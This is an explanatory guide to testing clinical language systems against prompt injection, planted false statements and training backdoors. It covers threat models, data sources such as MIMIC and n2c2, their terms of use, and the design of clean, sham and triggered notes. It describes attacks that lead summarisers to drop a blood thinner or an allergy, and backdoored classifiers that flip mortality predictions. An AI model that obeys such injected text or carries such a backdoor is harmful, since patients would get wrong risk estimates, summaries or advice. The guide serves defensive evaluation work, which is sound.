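# Testing clinical language systems with synthetic triggers: building the test notes and checking that the attack works

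## Clinical language systems and the ways text can mislead them

A clinical language system is software that turns written text about patients into something a hospital can use, such as a risk estimate, a billing code, a summary or an answer to a doctor's question. Much of that text comes from clinical notes, the free text that staff write in the course of care, such as discharge summaries. Developers want to use notes because they contain a lot of information that the more structured parts of a record, such as lab values and drug lists, leave out. But notes can contain anything someone chose to write, including false or hostile sentences, and the model receives those along with everything else.

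Researchers test whether text can mislead a clinical language system by inserting a chosen piece of text, called a trigger, into a note and comparing the system's output with and without it. The same trigger can severely distort one system's output and leave another's unchanged, because the systems use the text in quite different ways.

### Three systems that read clinical text

The simplest kind of clinical language system is a classifier, which returns a number or a category. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes one called NYUTron, built at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York. Its developers first trained it on 7.25 million notes by hiding words and having it fill them in, then trained it further on notes from patients whose outcomes they knew. One of its tasks is to estimate, from the notes available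 at admission, the chance that a patient will die during the stay. Its area under the curve (AUC) for this task was 94.9%, which means that if you pick one patient who died and one who survived, the model gives the higher risk to the one who died about 95% of the time. That figure comes from past records; the live trial covered only readmission within 30 days. Because a classifier like this outputs only a number, an attacker can raise or lower its estimate but can't make it write a false sentence.

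A summariser can fail in more ways because it writes text. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Lausanne University Hospital in which six openly available language models each summarised 40 real discharge letters in about 300 words for other health professionals. All six produced low-quality summaries, even though no one was attacking them. This matters for testing because a system that already omits important facts will sometimes omit the one an attacker wanted removed.

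The third kind of system looks up relevant text before it answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in clinical practice*, built one around a European cardiology guideline, which they split into overlapping passages of 1,000 characters. For each question, the system finds the five passages closest to it in meaning and passes them to a language model, which uses them to write the answer. In a system like this, the text that could mislead the model may be in a document that no one on the ward has opened.

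### Who can write what the system reads

Patients can get text into the record through intake forms and messages, parts of which staff paste or quote into the notes. Letters from referring clinics are added more or less whole. Staff also copy old notes into new ones, so a sentence can reappear in notes for later visits, where it may no longer be clear who first wrote it. If someone writes harmful text on purpose, the people who pass it on need not mean any harm.

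Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, say that imported notes and outside documents could contain hidden instructions for a system connected to the health record. They also consider the risk from suppliers of training data and models. In one experiment they cite, a model became more likely to produce harmful statements when medical misinformation made up 0.001% of its training text. For tools that retrieve documents or take actions, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* rates text read at the time of use as often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. That seems plausible, if only because far more people can write a letter that the tool will read than can tamper with its training data.

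Some clinicians already try to restrict whose writing a system uses. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) collects prompts that clinicians typed into a working record-search system, and one of them limits the search to notes written by physicians or advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. This restriction would exclude a patient's message but not a paragraph that a physician had copied from a referral letter.

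A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what they can write or alter, and what they want. In a workable threat model for a hospital running the three systems above, the attacker is someone whose words reach the record or the document library without anyone checking them for attacks, perhaps a patient, an employee of a referring clinic or a supplier of guidelines. They can write or alter the text of one note or document, but not the system's standing instructions, the clinician's question, or the model and its settings. They want a clinician to receive a wrong risk estimate, a summary with something important missing or false, or unsafe advice. A different attacker supplies training data or a ready-made model and can plant a hidden response before the hospital switches the system on, but still needs a way to get the right trigger into a note later.

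*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) is a benchmark for attacks that slip instructions into medical systems. The attacker controls either the user's question or the content of a retrieved document, and nothing else. In the document tests, the model always receives the poisoned document, so the results measure the chance of harm once the document has arrived, not how often it would arrive. The same limit applies when a tester types a trigger straight into a note.

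### An instruction, a false statement and a backdoor trigger

An injected instruction is a trigger that tells the model what to do, placed in text that the model should treat only as data. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the underlying fault as a mismatch of authority. Deciding what a web page contains doesn't give its author the right to redefine the task of a system that reads it. Similarly, a referring doctor may report that a patient takes a blood thinner, and the receiving hospital's software should use that fact, but the doctor has no authority to tell the software how to write its summary. Language models receive the task and the data as one stream of text and don't reliably keep the two apart.

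Injected instructions can be simple. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, the researchers ordered the system to recommend particular drugs or scans whatever the patient's condition. They added these orders to the system's own instructions, which takes more access than writing a note.

A planted statement misleads a model by asserting something clinically false. It contains no command, so a filter that looks for commands would miss it. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes how researchers took real discharge summaries and added one fabricated recommendation to each. One of them advised cold milk for a patient bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, and several models accepted it as ordinary guidance.

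The last kind of trigger works only if someone has trained a backdoor into the model, meaning a response that appears only when that trigger is present. In *BadCLM*, Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) built backdoored classifiers that predict death in hospital from the notes in MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records. They inserted short, clinically meaningless letter strings into some of the training notes and changed the outcome label on those notes to the one they wanted. They also adjusted the training so that parts of the model would focus on the strings. On notes without the trigger, the backdoored models did about as well as models without a backdoor (for ClinicalBERT, a model already trained on hospital notes, the AUC was 0.79 either way). With the trigger present, they gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time.

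Such a string works as a trigger only because of the model's training. The backdoored model has repeatedly seen it next to one label and has learned to predict that label when the string appears. A model that never saw the pairing should treat the string like a typing error, which might change the output very slightly but wouldn't specifically favour the attacker's answer. This follows from how people make backdoors. Lyu and colleagues didn't measure it, since they report the performance of models without the backdoor on clean notes only.

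A tester who inserts a trigger and sees no effect learns something different depending on the type of trigger. With an injected instruction, the model may have resisted that particular wording, which is mildly good news, although another wording might get through. The letter may also have been too long for the model, so that the instruction was cut off. With a planted statement, the model may have recognised the falsehood, left the sentence out for lack of space, or been doing a task to which the sentence was irrelevant. With a backdoor trigger, a model without a backdoor should show no effect, but neither would a backdoored model if the tester had guessed the wrong string, so the result gives almost no evidence about whether a backdoor exists. To learn how a backdoor behaves, testers generally need a model that they know has one, so they train it themselves.

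### One letter, three insertions

In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman goes home after a week in hospital with pneumonia. Her discharge letter records an irregular heartbeat, a blood thinner to prevent strokes, and a kidney test due in ten days. A summariser will shorten the letter for her family doctor. A retrieval system will use it when a clinic nurse asks what follow-up the patient needs. If she comes back to hospital, a classifier will combine it with her admission notes to estimate her risk of dying.

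The tester makes three versions of the letter. The clean note is the original, unchanged. The sham note adds a harmless sentence at the end of the medication section, perhaps about where the patient collects her prescriptions. The triggered note has the trigger in that same place. Without the sham note, the tester couldn't tell whether the trigger's content caused a change in the system's output or whether any extra sentence would have done so.

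For the first triggered note, the tester adds a sentence instructing the software to leave the blood thinner out of anything it writes. If the summariser follows the instruction, the family doctor gets a fluent summary that omits the blood thinner. The retrieval system might also follow it when answering the nurse's question. The classifier can't, because it doesn't generate text. Its risk estimate may shift a little because the letter now contains some odd words, but that shift shouldn't be counted as a successful injection.

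For the second, the tester adds a false statement in the letter's clinical style, saying that the patient bled badly on the drug and must not take it again. This can affect all three systems. The summary may repeat the statement, and the nurse may be told that the drug is forbidden. The classifier may also raise the risk, which is reasonable because a serious bleed suggests higher risk and the model cannot check whether it happened.

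The third gets a short, meaningless string. The summariser came from an honest source, so its summary should look like the one from the sham note. But if the hospital's classifier came from someone who had trained it to answer "will survive" whenever the string appears, the estimated risk drops however ill the patient is on her return, and a person reading the letter sees only what looks like a typing error.

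### What counts as success

The attack success rate is the share of triggered notes on which the system does what the attacker wanted, under a stated rule for counting. Different rules can give different rates for the same set of attacks. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated chats between patients and three small commercial models, with instructions inserted into the patient's messages. They counted an attack as successful if the model made an unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn, and 102 of 108 attacks (94%) succeeded. The unsafe recommendation persisted at the sixth turn in 75 of the 108 (69%).

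The rate also needs a baseline, because the models made an unsafe recommendation in 4 of the 108 chats without an injection. The net effect is the rate of the unwanted output on triggered notes minus the rate on sham notes. Lee, Jun and colleagues made a similar comparison, but their control chats were clean rather than sham because they had no inserted text.

A classifier's attack success rate can be misleading unless it is compared with how often the model predicts the target label without the trigger. In the MIMIC-III test set that Lyu and colleagues used, 2,748 of 3,107 hospital stays ended with the patient alive. If a tester put a "will survive" trigger into the notes for every stay and counted every prediction of survival as a success, a perfectly accurate model that ignored the trigger would score 88%. Lyu and colleagues' own result doesn't depend on this imbalance, because they also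 trained a backdoor towards predicting death, and it succeeded just as often.

People often confuse three questions about a test like this: whether the output changed, whether it changed as the attacker wanted, and whether the change could hurt a patient.

A changed output alone is weak evidence that an attack worked. Divergence is any measured difference between a system's outputs on two versions of the same note, and repeated runs or harmless edits can also produce it. The amount that appears without an attack is the noise floor. Jung and colleagues asked their cardiology system one question 100 times, with the model's randomness setting at zero, and 5 of the answers contained claims that the retrieved passages didn't support. When the question followed ten earlier questions and answers, the number of such answers was 40. A tester who ran each note once could easily have mistaken one of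 them for the effect of a trigger. Statistical tests are needed to judge whether a divergence exceeds the noise floor.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to its harm. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave feedback on machine-written summaries, and one summary had changed a patient's "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe". This one-word error occurred without an attack and might have led a doctor towards the wrong treatment. A trigger that made a summariser reorder a whole letter would cause a far larger change but might do no harm.

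Testers assess harm with a judge, which is a person or language model that scores outputs against a written rubric, usually with grades of severity. Lee, Jang and Choi's judge grades each response from 0 to 4. They count an attack as successful from grade 2 upwards and as a clinical harm event from grade 3. The two rates often differed, and the gap was wider when the inserted instructions were in a retrieved document than when they were in the user's question. Both rates measure how bad the answer was, not whether the model followed the inserted instructions, so Lee, Jang and Choi's "attack success rate" is a measure of harm.

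It helps to ask separately whether an attack achieved its aim and whether it harmed the patient. In the invented letter, the summariser might ignore the instruction about the blood thinner, but the odd sentence might still cause it to omit the kidney test. The attack would then have failed by the attacker's standard, but the patient would miss a test she needed.

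## Choosing the notes and keeping to their terms of use

A tester could write a letter like the one about the woman with pneumonia in a few minutes, but a test needs many notes, so testers usually take them from existing collections. The choice of collection limits what they can conclude, because a trigger that works on intensive-care notes may not work on a dermatology letter. It also limits which systems they can test, because the owners of the most realistic notes restrict where testers may send them.

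### Real notes from hospitals

MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV-Note both come from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers over 40,000 patients who stayed in the hospital's critical care units between 2001 and 2012, according to *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016). It has many types of note, including doctors' progress notes, nursing notes, discharge summaries and imaging reports.

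*MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains only two types of note: 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and 2,321,355 radiology reports from 237,427 patients. Someone who wants to put a trigger in a nursing note therefore needs MIMIC-III. However, MIMIC-IV-Note covers a wider range of patients because it isn't restricted to intensive care.

Neither collection includes patient messages, intake forms or referral letters as separate note types, and these are the easiest places for an outsider to write something. A tester therefore has to insert the trigger as if a member of staff had already copied it into the hospital's own note. The notes in both collections also follow one hospital's templates and abbreviations. Barlas examined MIMIC-IV's data sources, structure and access process in *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset* and concluded that the dataset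 needs fuller documentation.

PhysioNet, the platform that distributes both, gives access only to researchers who have taken a course in human-subjects research, passed its credentialing check and signed a data use agreement. In June 2026 PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026) warned applicants to expect significant delays. Since July 2025 PhysioNet has also blocked some controlled-access datasets for users in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, to comply with a US rule on bulk personal data.

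The n2c2 sets, known as i2b2 until 2018, are much smaller. Organisers compiled them for contests in clinical language processing, mostly from the records of Partners HealthCare, another Boston hospital group. n2c2's *Data Sets* lists 889 discharge summaries from the 2006 contest, 1,237 from 2008, 1,243 from 2009, and 1,304 records of 296 patients from 2014. The 2010 and 2011 sets add notes from other hospitals, including some in Pittsburgh.

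They are useful mainly because people have already annotated many of the notes by hand. In the 2009 set, for example, contestants marked the medications in 251 summaries. If a trigger is supposed to make a summariser drop a drug, the tester can check the output against those annotations instead of paying a clinician to make them. But the organisers chose patients to suit each contest (for 2014, to study heart disease in people with diabetes), so a success rate from one set may not apply to hospital patients in general.

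The collections also overlap. One of the two 2018 sets reuses 288 patients from the 2014 data, and the other consists of 505 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. A tester who finds the same effect in MIMIC-III and in those 505 summaries may have measured some of the same notes twice.

CARMEN-I, which PhysioNet also hosts, is a source of referral letters. Its 2,000 records from Hospital Clínic in Barcelona date from March 2020 to March 2022 and also include discharge letters and radiology reports. They are mainly in Spanish, with some Catalan, so they can't directly replace English notes.

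### Samples and published cases

MTSamples is a website of sample medical transcriptions from many specialties. *dataset_mtsamples* documents one scraped copy with 4,999 rows, each containing a specialty, a title, keywords and the text of the note. Anyone can download this copy without applying for access. It's useful for checking whether a trigger that works on a discharge summary also works on, say, an operation report or a delivery note.

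The drawback is that nobody vouches for the samples, which various users supplied, and a reader can't tell which ones describe a real patient. The copy is labelled public domain, but the person who scraped the site may not have had the right to release the notes on their writers' behalf. This is probably a minor problem for running a test but a bigger one for republishing the text.

Published case reports are easier to trace. *Enhancing Clinical Note Generation with ICD-10, Clinical Ontology Knowledge Graphs, and Chain-of-Thought* (Makohon, Najafi and colleagues, 2025) used CodiEsp, a set of 1,000 Spanish cases with diagnosis and procedure codes, translated into English. A tester can check a coding system's output against those codes. But doctors write case reports for strangers, mostly about unusual patients, and leave out the copied paragraphs, long drug lists and private abbreviations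 that fill a working record. A trigger may be easier for a model to detect in such tidy text. The terms for reuse depend on the journal.

Some ready-made test sets avoid patient records or already contain errors. MPIB, the benchmark of injected instructions, starts from medical questions and answers, and MEDEC consists of clinical texts with deliberately added mistakes.

### Notes written by language models

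A language model can write as many notes as a tester wants, whether from scratch, from a list of diagnoses, or by rephrasing real notes. Rephrasing should be the easiest, because the real note already contains all the facts.

Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had three small open models rephrase 4.6 million MIMIC notes. They trained classifiers on some of the rephrased notes and tested them on others, then did the same with real notes. The two sets of classifiers were about equally good at predicting death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and the billing group for a stay. When the models had rephrased each note in one go, the classifiers using rephrased notes scored 4 to 10 percent lower than those using real notes at choosing from roughly 8,000 diagnosis codes.

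The lower score reflects lost details. In a smaller sample, Liu and colleagues used another model to break the original and rephrased notes into single factual claims and check each claim against the other version. Llama, one of the three rephrasing models, kept about 59% of the original claims, but only 31% for notes longer than 2,000 words. Splitting the long notes into pieces of about 150 words raised this to 79%, although slightly more of Llama's output was then unsupported by the original.

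Rephrased notes may therefore be good enough for trigger tests on a mortality classifier but poor for tests on a summariser. Suppose the attacker wants a summary to omit the kidney test. If the rephrasing model has already dropped the kidney test from the note, the attack has nothing to remove, and the tester may count the omission as a success.

If systems make more mistakes on real notes than on synthetic ones, a test on synthetic notes will make a system look safer than it is. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Patients Reading Clinical Notes*, Mannhardt, Bondi-Kelly and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simplify and explain twelve notes for patients, and three clinicians checked the results. Errors were more common on the eight real notes, donated by patients with a history of breast cancer, than on the four synthetic ones.

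That difference is weak evidence. A clinician, not a model, wrote the four synthetic notes and aimed for intermediate difficulty, so the real notes may have been harder. GPT-4 is also an old model. Liu and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, but they trained a separate classifier for each kind of note. Their results show how much useful information the notes hold, but not whether one finished system would make more mistakes on the real ones. To find out, a tester would have to run the same system on real notes and on synthetic versions of them, and have clinicians check both sets of outputs without knowing which was which.

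### What the terms of use allow

Everyone who gets access to MIMIC promises PhysioNet not to share that access with anyone else. According to PhysioNet's notice *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (24 September 2025), prohibited sharing with third parties includes sending the data through an API (the connection through which a program uses another company's model) or using it on an online platform. Third-party model services must not store or retain MIMIC data, and researchers are responsible for complying with the agreement. PhysioNet strongly recommends running models locally.

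In the same notice, PhysioNet advises people who do use cloud services or APIs to verify that the service retains nothing, doesn't train on the data and allows no human review. It warns that even a service that claims zero retention may not meet these conditions because of internal processing, logging or caching. It advises researchers not to use a service if they can't fully verify what happens to the data.

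These two parts of the notice are hard to reconcile. A strict reading bars anyone from sending MIMIC notes to a commercial model at all, while a looser one allows it after they check the settings. A tester relying on the looser reading should get a written answer from PhysioNet first. Older studies are a poor guide because PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) suggested particular services from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Anthropic, whereas the 2025 notice endorses none.

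Trigger tests raise two further problems. First, the 2023 notice told users of Microsoft's service to opt out of human review, partly on the grounds that misuse was unlikely. A tester may have trouble making that case, because a provider's abuse monitoring might flag notes full of injected instructions. Second, if a commercial model scores the outputs, it will receive summaries of MIMIC notes, which contain much of the same information as the notes.

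The n2c2 terms are stricter still. Under Partners HealthCare's *Data Use and Confidentiality Agreement* for academic users, a researcher may use the notes to test a tool but may not share them with any other person or entity without prior written consent, even if the recipient promises not to retain them.

So a tester who wants to attack a commercial model will mostly have to use case reports, MTSamples or newly written notes. Notes that a model has rephrased from MIMIC don't avoid its restrictions, because they are derived from it. PhysioNet keeps Liu and colleagues' rephrased notes under credentialed access, as it does the GPT-3.5 discharge summaries of Falis, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *MIMIC-IV-Ext-GPT-3_5-Generated-Discharge-Summaries-for-Low-Resource-Codes*. It helps to run an open model locally on both MIMIC and the unrestricted notes, with the same triggers. If its attack success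 rates are similar on the two, that is some reason to think the commercial model's rate isn't peculiar to the unrestricted notes.

Another rule applies to publishing triggered notes. In its *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), PhysioNet asks researchers to treat any derived dataset or model as containing sensitive information and, if they share it, to do so on PhysioNet under the same agreement as the source data. A MIMIC note with one added sentence is clearly derived, and so is the sham version. The guidance also covers a classifier trained on MIMIC notes to contain a backdoor. If the name of the dataset or model includes "MIMIC", it must also include "Ext", as in *MIMIC-III-Ext-Notes* (2026), an annotated set for evaluating language models.

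The data use agreement requires anyone who openly publishes results to release the code behind them, which here might contain working attack text. Researchers could publish the code for choosing notes and inserting text, and keep the triggers in a separate file with the notes on PhysioNet. The agreement doesn't mention such cases, so it's also worth asking whether this is allowed.

### Which notes to sample

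The test notes should be the same type that the system reads in use. Liu and colleagues' readmission classifiers read only the discharge summary, while their mortality classifiers read the notes staff had written up to one day after admission to intensive care. A discharge summary would be the wrong place for a trigger in a test of mortality prediction, because staff write it once they know the outcome, and it often reveals whether the patient died.

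A simple random sample from MIMIC-IV-Note would be mostly short radiology reports with a fixed layout, because radiology reports outnumber discharge summaries by seven to one. It's better to decide how many notes of each type, length and specialty the test needs, then draw at random within each group. Length is especially important because models lose more detail from long notes, and some older classifiers cut off everything after the first few hundred words, so they may miss a trigger near the end of a long note.

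Many patients have several notes, with an average of 2.3 discharge summaries per patient in MIMIC-IV-Note and 4.4 records per patient in the 2014 n2c2 set. Since staff copy old text into new notes, a patient's notes may share whole paragraphs, and a trigger that works in one will probably work in the others. If 40 notes come from 10 patients, treating them as 40 independent results makes the success rate look more certain than it is. The simplest remedy is to use one note per patient.

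Testers need two separate groups of notes if they adjust anything before measuring, for example by training a backdoored classifier or choosing among several wordings of a trigger. They should make the adjustments on one group and measure on the other. The notes should be split by patient. Otherwise the clean version of a note could be in the training group and the triggered version in the test group. The classifier might then give the right answer because it memorized the patient's details in training, which would make the trigger look weaker than it is.

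The tester assigns each patient to a group before making the clean, sham and triggered versions of the notes, so that all of a patient's versions stay together. This is easy in MIMIC-IV-Note because every note's identifier includes the patient's number. The MTSamples copy has no patient numbers, so the tester can only remove duplicates and near-duplicates before splitting. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV-Note cover some of the same years at the same hospital, so the same patients may appear in both the training and test data even if the tester trains on one dataset and tests on the other.

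### Gaps where the names and dates were

Hospitals have to remove names, dates and other details that could identify a patient before releasing notes. In MIMIC-IV-Note, Johnson and colleagues replaced each of these with three underscores. If the letter about the woman with pneumonia were in that collection, it would still include a kidney test due "in ten days", but underscores would replace the family doctor's name and any specific date for the test.

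Liu and colleagues found that the rephrasing models occasionally filled these gaps with made-up names and dates. In a trigger test, such inventions add to the noise floor, and a tester could mistake one for an effect of the trigger. A planted statement containing a full date would also stand out among the underscores, one of several surface clues an insertion can leave.

MIMIC-III's makers shifted each patient's dates by a random amount, so hospital stays appear to take place between 2100 and 2200. The intervals between events are still correct, but patients who were over 89 appear in the database as more than 300 years old. A system that reads both the notes and the patient's recorded age may react to these impossible ages.

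Testers can fill the gaps with invented details before they make the three versions of each note. *Annotated MIMIC-IV discharge summaries for a study on deidentification of names* (2023) provides names and note templates that could help. All three versions must have the same invented details, or testers will measure the effect of a different name along with that of the trigger. The filled-in notes are still derived from MIMIC, so the same rules apply to them.

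### Notes the model has already seen

The test notes may have been in a model's training data. Sometimes this is certain. EntityBERT, a family of models that PhysioNet distributes, and ClinicalBERT, which Lyu and colleagues used for their backdoors, were both trained on MIMIC-III notes. With commercial models, testers usually can't know, because the companies don't publish full lists of their training data. MTSamples and published case reports are on the open web, so it's safest to assume that a large model was trained on them.

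Access controls make exposure less likely but don't rule it out. The terms for the n2c2 notes forbid any redistribution, yet in May 2020 Harvard, which now manages the notes, sent GitHub a copyright notice about copies that someone had posted there (Harvard, 2020). Anyone collecting web pages for training could have picked up the copies before then.

Previous exposure to the notes could bias a test in either direction. A model that remembers the original note might leave out a planted statement because it doesn't fit, making the model look more resistant than it would be with a new patient. It might also repeat a remembered summary regardless of what the note contains, which would hide both the attack's effects and the model's ordinary mistakes.

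A tester can give a locally run model the first half of a note and check whether it continues the note word for word. If it does, the note was almost certainly in its training data. A failure to do so proves very little, because models memorize only some of their training text. A better check is to have clinicians write a few dozen new notes after the model's release and run the same triggers on them. If the attack succeeds much more often on the new notes than on old ones of similar length and type, the results from the old notes are probably too optimistic.

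## Building triggered notes and their controls

Once the notes are chosen and split by patient, the tester can make the versions that the system will read. It's best to decide what counts as failure before writing any triggers. A tester who writes the triggers first can easily choose the rule that makes them look strongest, without meaning to cheat.

An invented test illustrates the steps. It checks whether an injected instruction can make a summariser leave out a patient's drug allergy. It uses 200 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV-Note, each from a different patient.

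### Fixing the task and the failure

The tester writes down the task exactly as the system will receive it, including the standing instructions. In the example, an open model on the tester's own computer condenses each note to about 300 words for the family doctor, and its standing instructions tell it to include allergies. Without that instruction, omitting an allergy might be a defensible way to save space.

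The tester then chooses the one kind of output that counts as failure. Here, failure means omitting a recorded drug allergy, and the tester picks notes that record exactly one. If the note records a penicillin allergy, an output that mentions only "allergies" fails because the family doctor couldn't act on it. An output that says the patient has no known allergies also fails, and is more dangerous. Refusals and gibberish omit the allergy too, but they belong in a separate category because they aren't the plausible summary that the attacker wanted.

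An overall quality score would be a poor substitute for such a rule. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) had language models write the hospital-course section of a discharge summary from a patient's earlier notes in MIMIC-III. They inserted into one of those notes a diagnosis that their search hadn't found in the record, worded as a possibility. With their main model, the diagnosis newly appeared in 25% of outputs when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16% when it was one that rarely does. Quality scores for the whole output did not detectably change.

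The tester should also confirm that each note states the allergy. In *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025), a medical expert reviewed model-written summaries and found that some lacked key details, partly because the source notes often didn't contain the follow-up plan.

### Choosing what the trigger says

The threat model determines the kind of trigger. In the example, the attacker works at a referring clinic and can't alter the model, which rules out a backdoor. Since the attacker wants to make a true fact disappear, an injected instruction is the most direct method.

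The attacker's aim can greatly affect the success rate. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports 3,000 injection trials on industrial documents. Depending on the task, attacks that falsified content succeeded in 74% to 97% of trials, and attacks that suppressed content succeeded in 27% to 78%. An omission rate measured in one summariser may therefore not hold for other tasks.

The trigger can be a rare string of characters or an ordinary phrase. Rare strings are the usual choice for backdoors because they almost never occur in notes by accident and have no clinical meaning that could confuse the result. If the model has no backdoor, someone has to search for a string that works. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of injected instructions in long documents, includes such a search. It uses access to the model's internals to adjust the text until the model is likely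 to give the attacker's chosen answer. Few people at a referring clinic could run this kind of search.

Strange strings can also distort the scoring. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) warn in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such strings may confuse a model into giving responses that automated judges wrongly count as successes. This is another reason to count gibberish separately.

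Ordinary phrases fit the threat model better because anyone can write one and it can survive retyping. But they carry meaning, so a phrase's topic or tone may change the output even if the model ignores the instruction. The tester needs good controls to distinguish this effect from the model following the instruction. An ordinary phrase is still the better choice for the allergy test.

### Who writes the triggers, and how many

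Clinicians can write triggers by hand, which is slow but lets someone with medical knowledge control every sentence. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues had three clinicians prepare 1,500 test scenarios for medical language models. A small group of writers will tend to repeat its habits, and the paper's authors all work for one company, John Snow Labs.

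A language model can quickly produce far more variety, but its text also follows patterns. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci used a model to write their insertions, and about 95% of them repeated the official title of a diagnosis code word for word, which isn't how clinicians usually write. When a second model wrote insertions for the same diagnoses, the main summariser picked them up only about half as often. The second model's insertions were much shorter, typically 5 or 6 added words instead of 16. Among insertions of 7 to 12 words, the two models' success rates were about the same (13.5% and 14.3%). Length is therefore a likely explanation for the difference, though these groups were small. A tester who had used only one model would have had no sign that length might matter.

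A sensible compromise is for a person to write a few triggers, have a model suggest rewordings, and approve or reject each rewording before running any of them.

Testing with only one wording is risky because the choice could make the same model look fairly resistant or very vulnerable. On an email-summarising task in *LongPIBench*, five standard attack templates succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B in 20% to 25% of cases, while a sixth, in which the attacker posed as someone in authority, succeeded in 70%. On a paper-reviewing task, all six succeeded every time. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), which covers instructions hidden in research papers, reports that wording had the largest effect of the features tested.

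The source given for a sentence can matter as much as its content. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one sentence naming a wrong answer to each of 8,627 medical questions. When the sentence cited an authority such as a clinical guideline, GPT-5.4 chose that answer 71 percentage points more often than when the sentence was absent. The increase was 53 points when the sentence cited no source and only 4 points when it was credited to the patient.

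Linzmayer and Elhadad took the sources from an existing benchmark, in which each question has one source and one type of false claim. Some types were mostly attributed to the patient, so the effects of type and source are hard to separate. A tester building a new set can avoid this by randomly assigning each wording to an equal number of notes.

The allergy test uses four wordings, each in 50 notes. Two are presented as coming from someone in authority, and two have no stated source. All four instruct the software to leave out the allergy, and none gives a medical reason.

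### Place and length

The evidence on where to put a trigger conflicts. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* found that instructions at the bottom of a paper worked substantially better on Gemini-3-Flash than instructions at the top, a quarter of the way down or in the middle. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which studies attacks that plant false memories in AI agents, found the reverse. By one of its measures, attacks on Kimi-K2.6 succeeded 58% of the time when placed in the middle of a document and 3% when placed after its end. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 8% and 4%. The agents had a defence against instructions in documents, and the attacks were adapted to it, which may explain the conflicting result. In *LongPIBench*, attacks remained effective at the beginning, middle and end.

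A tester can't pick the strongest position in advance, so it's safer to use more than one, especially if the system has a filter for injected instructions. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) describes filters that did well when an attack was in the same position as in their training data and much worse when it was elsewhere. A test with only one position could therefore overstate or understate how well such a filter works.

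Each position also makes clinical sense in a discharge summary. The end usually contains instructions for the patient or the next doctor, so a sentence giving an order looks natural there. The middle describes the hospital stay and its background, and staff are more likely to paste in a paragraph from a referral letter there. In the example, half the notes with each wording have the trigger at the end of the hospital-course section, and the other half at the end of the note.

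A longer trigger gives an attacker more room to persuade, but staff can notice it more easily and the tester has more to match in the controls. Repeating a trigger may not help, since repetition didn't steadily raise success in the *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* tests. The allergy test uses each trigger once and keeps all four between 15 and 25 words. The triggers follow the style of the surrounding note, with no unusual headings, capitals or symbols.

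### What each control rules out

If the output for the clean note mentions the allergy and the output for the triggered note doesn't, the trigger is only one possible cause, and each control rules out one of the others.

The first control is to run the clean note again with the same settings, which shows how often the output changes through random variation alone. Linzmayer and Elhadad repeated 444 questions that one model had answered correctly on the first try, asking each several times with no misleading sentence. The model got 20.5% of the repeats wrong, but only 5.2% of the repeats produced the particular wrong answer that the attack would have promoted. Counting only that answer as a failure therefore reduces this noise but does not remove it.

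*The Model Knows Better* (2026), a study of injected text in medical decision systems, counts attack success only among cases that the system answered correctly without an attack, on the grounds that an attack can't spoil an answer that was already wrong. But some of those answers were correct by chance and would have changed on a second run without any attack. The allergy test therefore keeps all 200 notes in the analysis and uses the second clean run to estimate how many omissions to expect by chance.

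The second control is the sham note, which shows whether inserting any text would have had the same effect. An experiment on prompts gives an idea of how large this effect can be. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) tested a prompt that made models set out the evidence under four headings and avoid firm conclusions when it was insufficient. The rate of overconfident answers that a judge considered unsafe fell from 46.7% to 22.9%. With the same headings but no instruction to hold back, it fell to 37.7%. More than a third of the improvement therefore came from the structure, which Afrasyab would have credited to the instruction without that control.

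In another part of their study, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci padded patient records with copied passages or standard filler, which made up as much as half of the final text. The outputs stayed about as good as before. Summaries written by a language model, inserted at the same points and lengths, made the outputs worse, but the drop was only about half the typical run-to-run variation in a single output. Without matched controls, it would be very hard to tell what caused such a small effect.

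The sham sentence should have the same position, style and approximate length as the trigger. It should contain a harmless detail unrelated to the allergy, such as where the patient collects prescriptions. A sham sentence that mentioned allergies might make the model more likely to include them, which would lower the failure rate on sham notes and exaggerate the net effect. If the tester suspects that merely mentioning allergies changes the output, an additional sham note that mentions them should be tested in a separate run.

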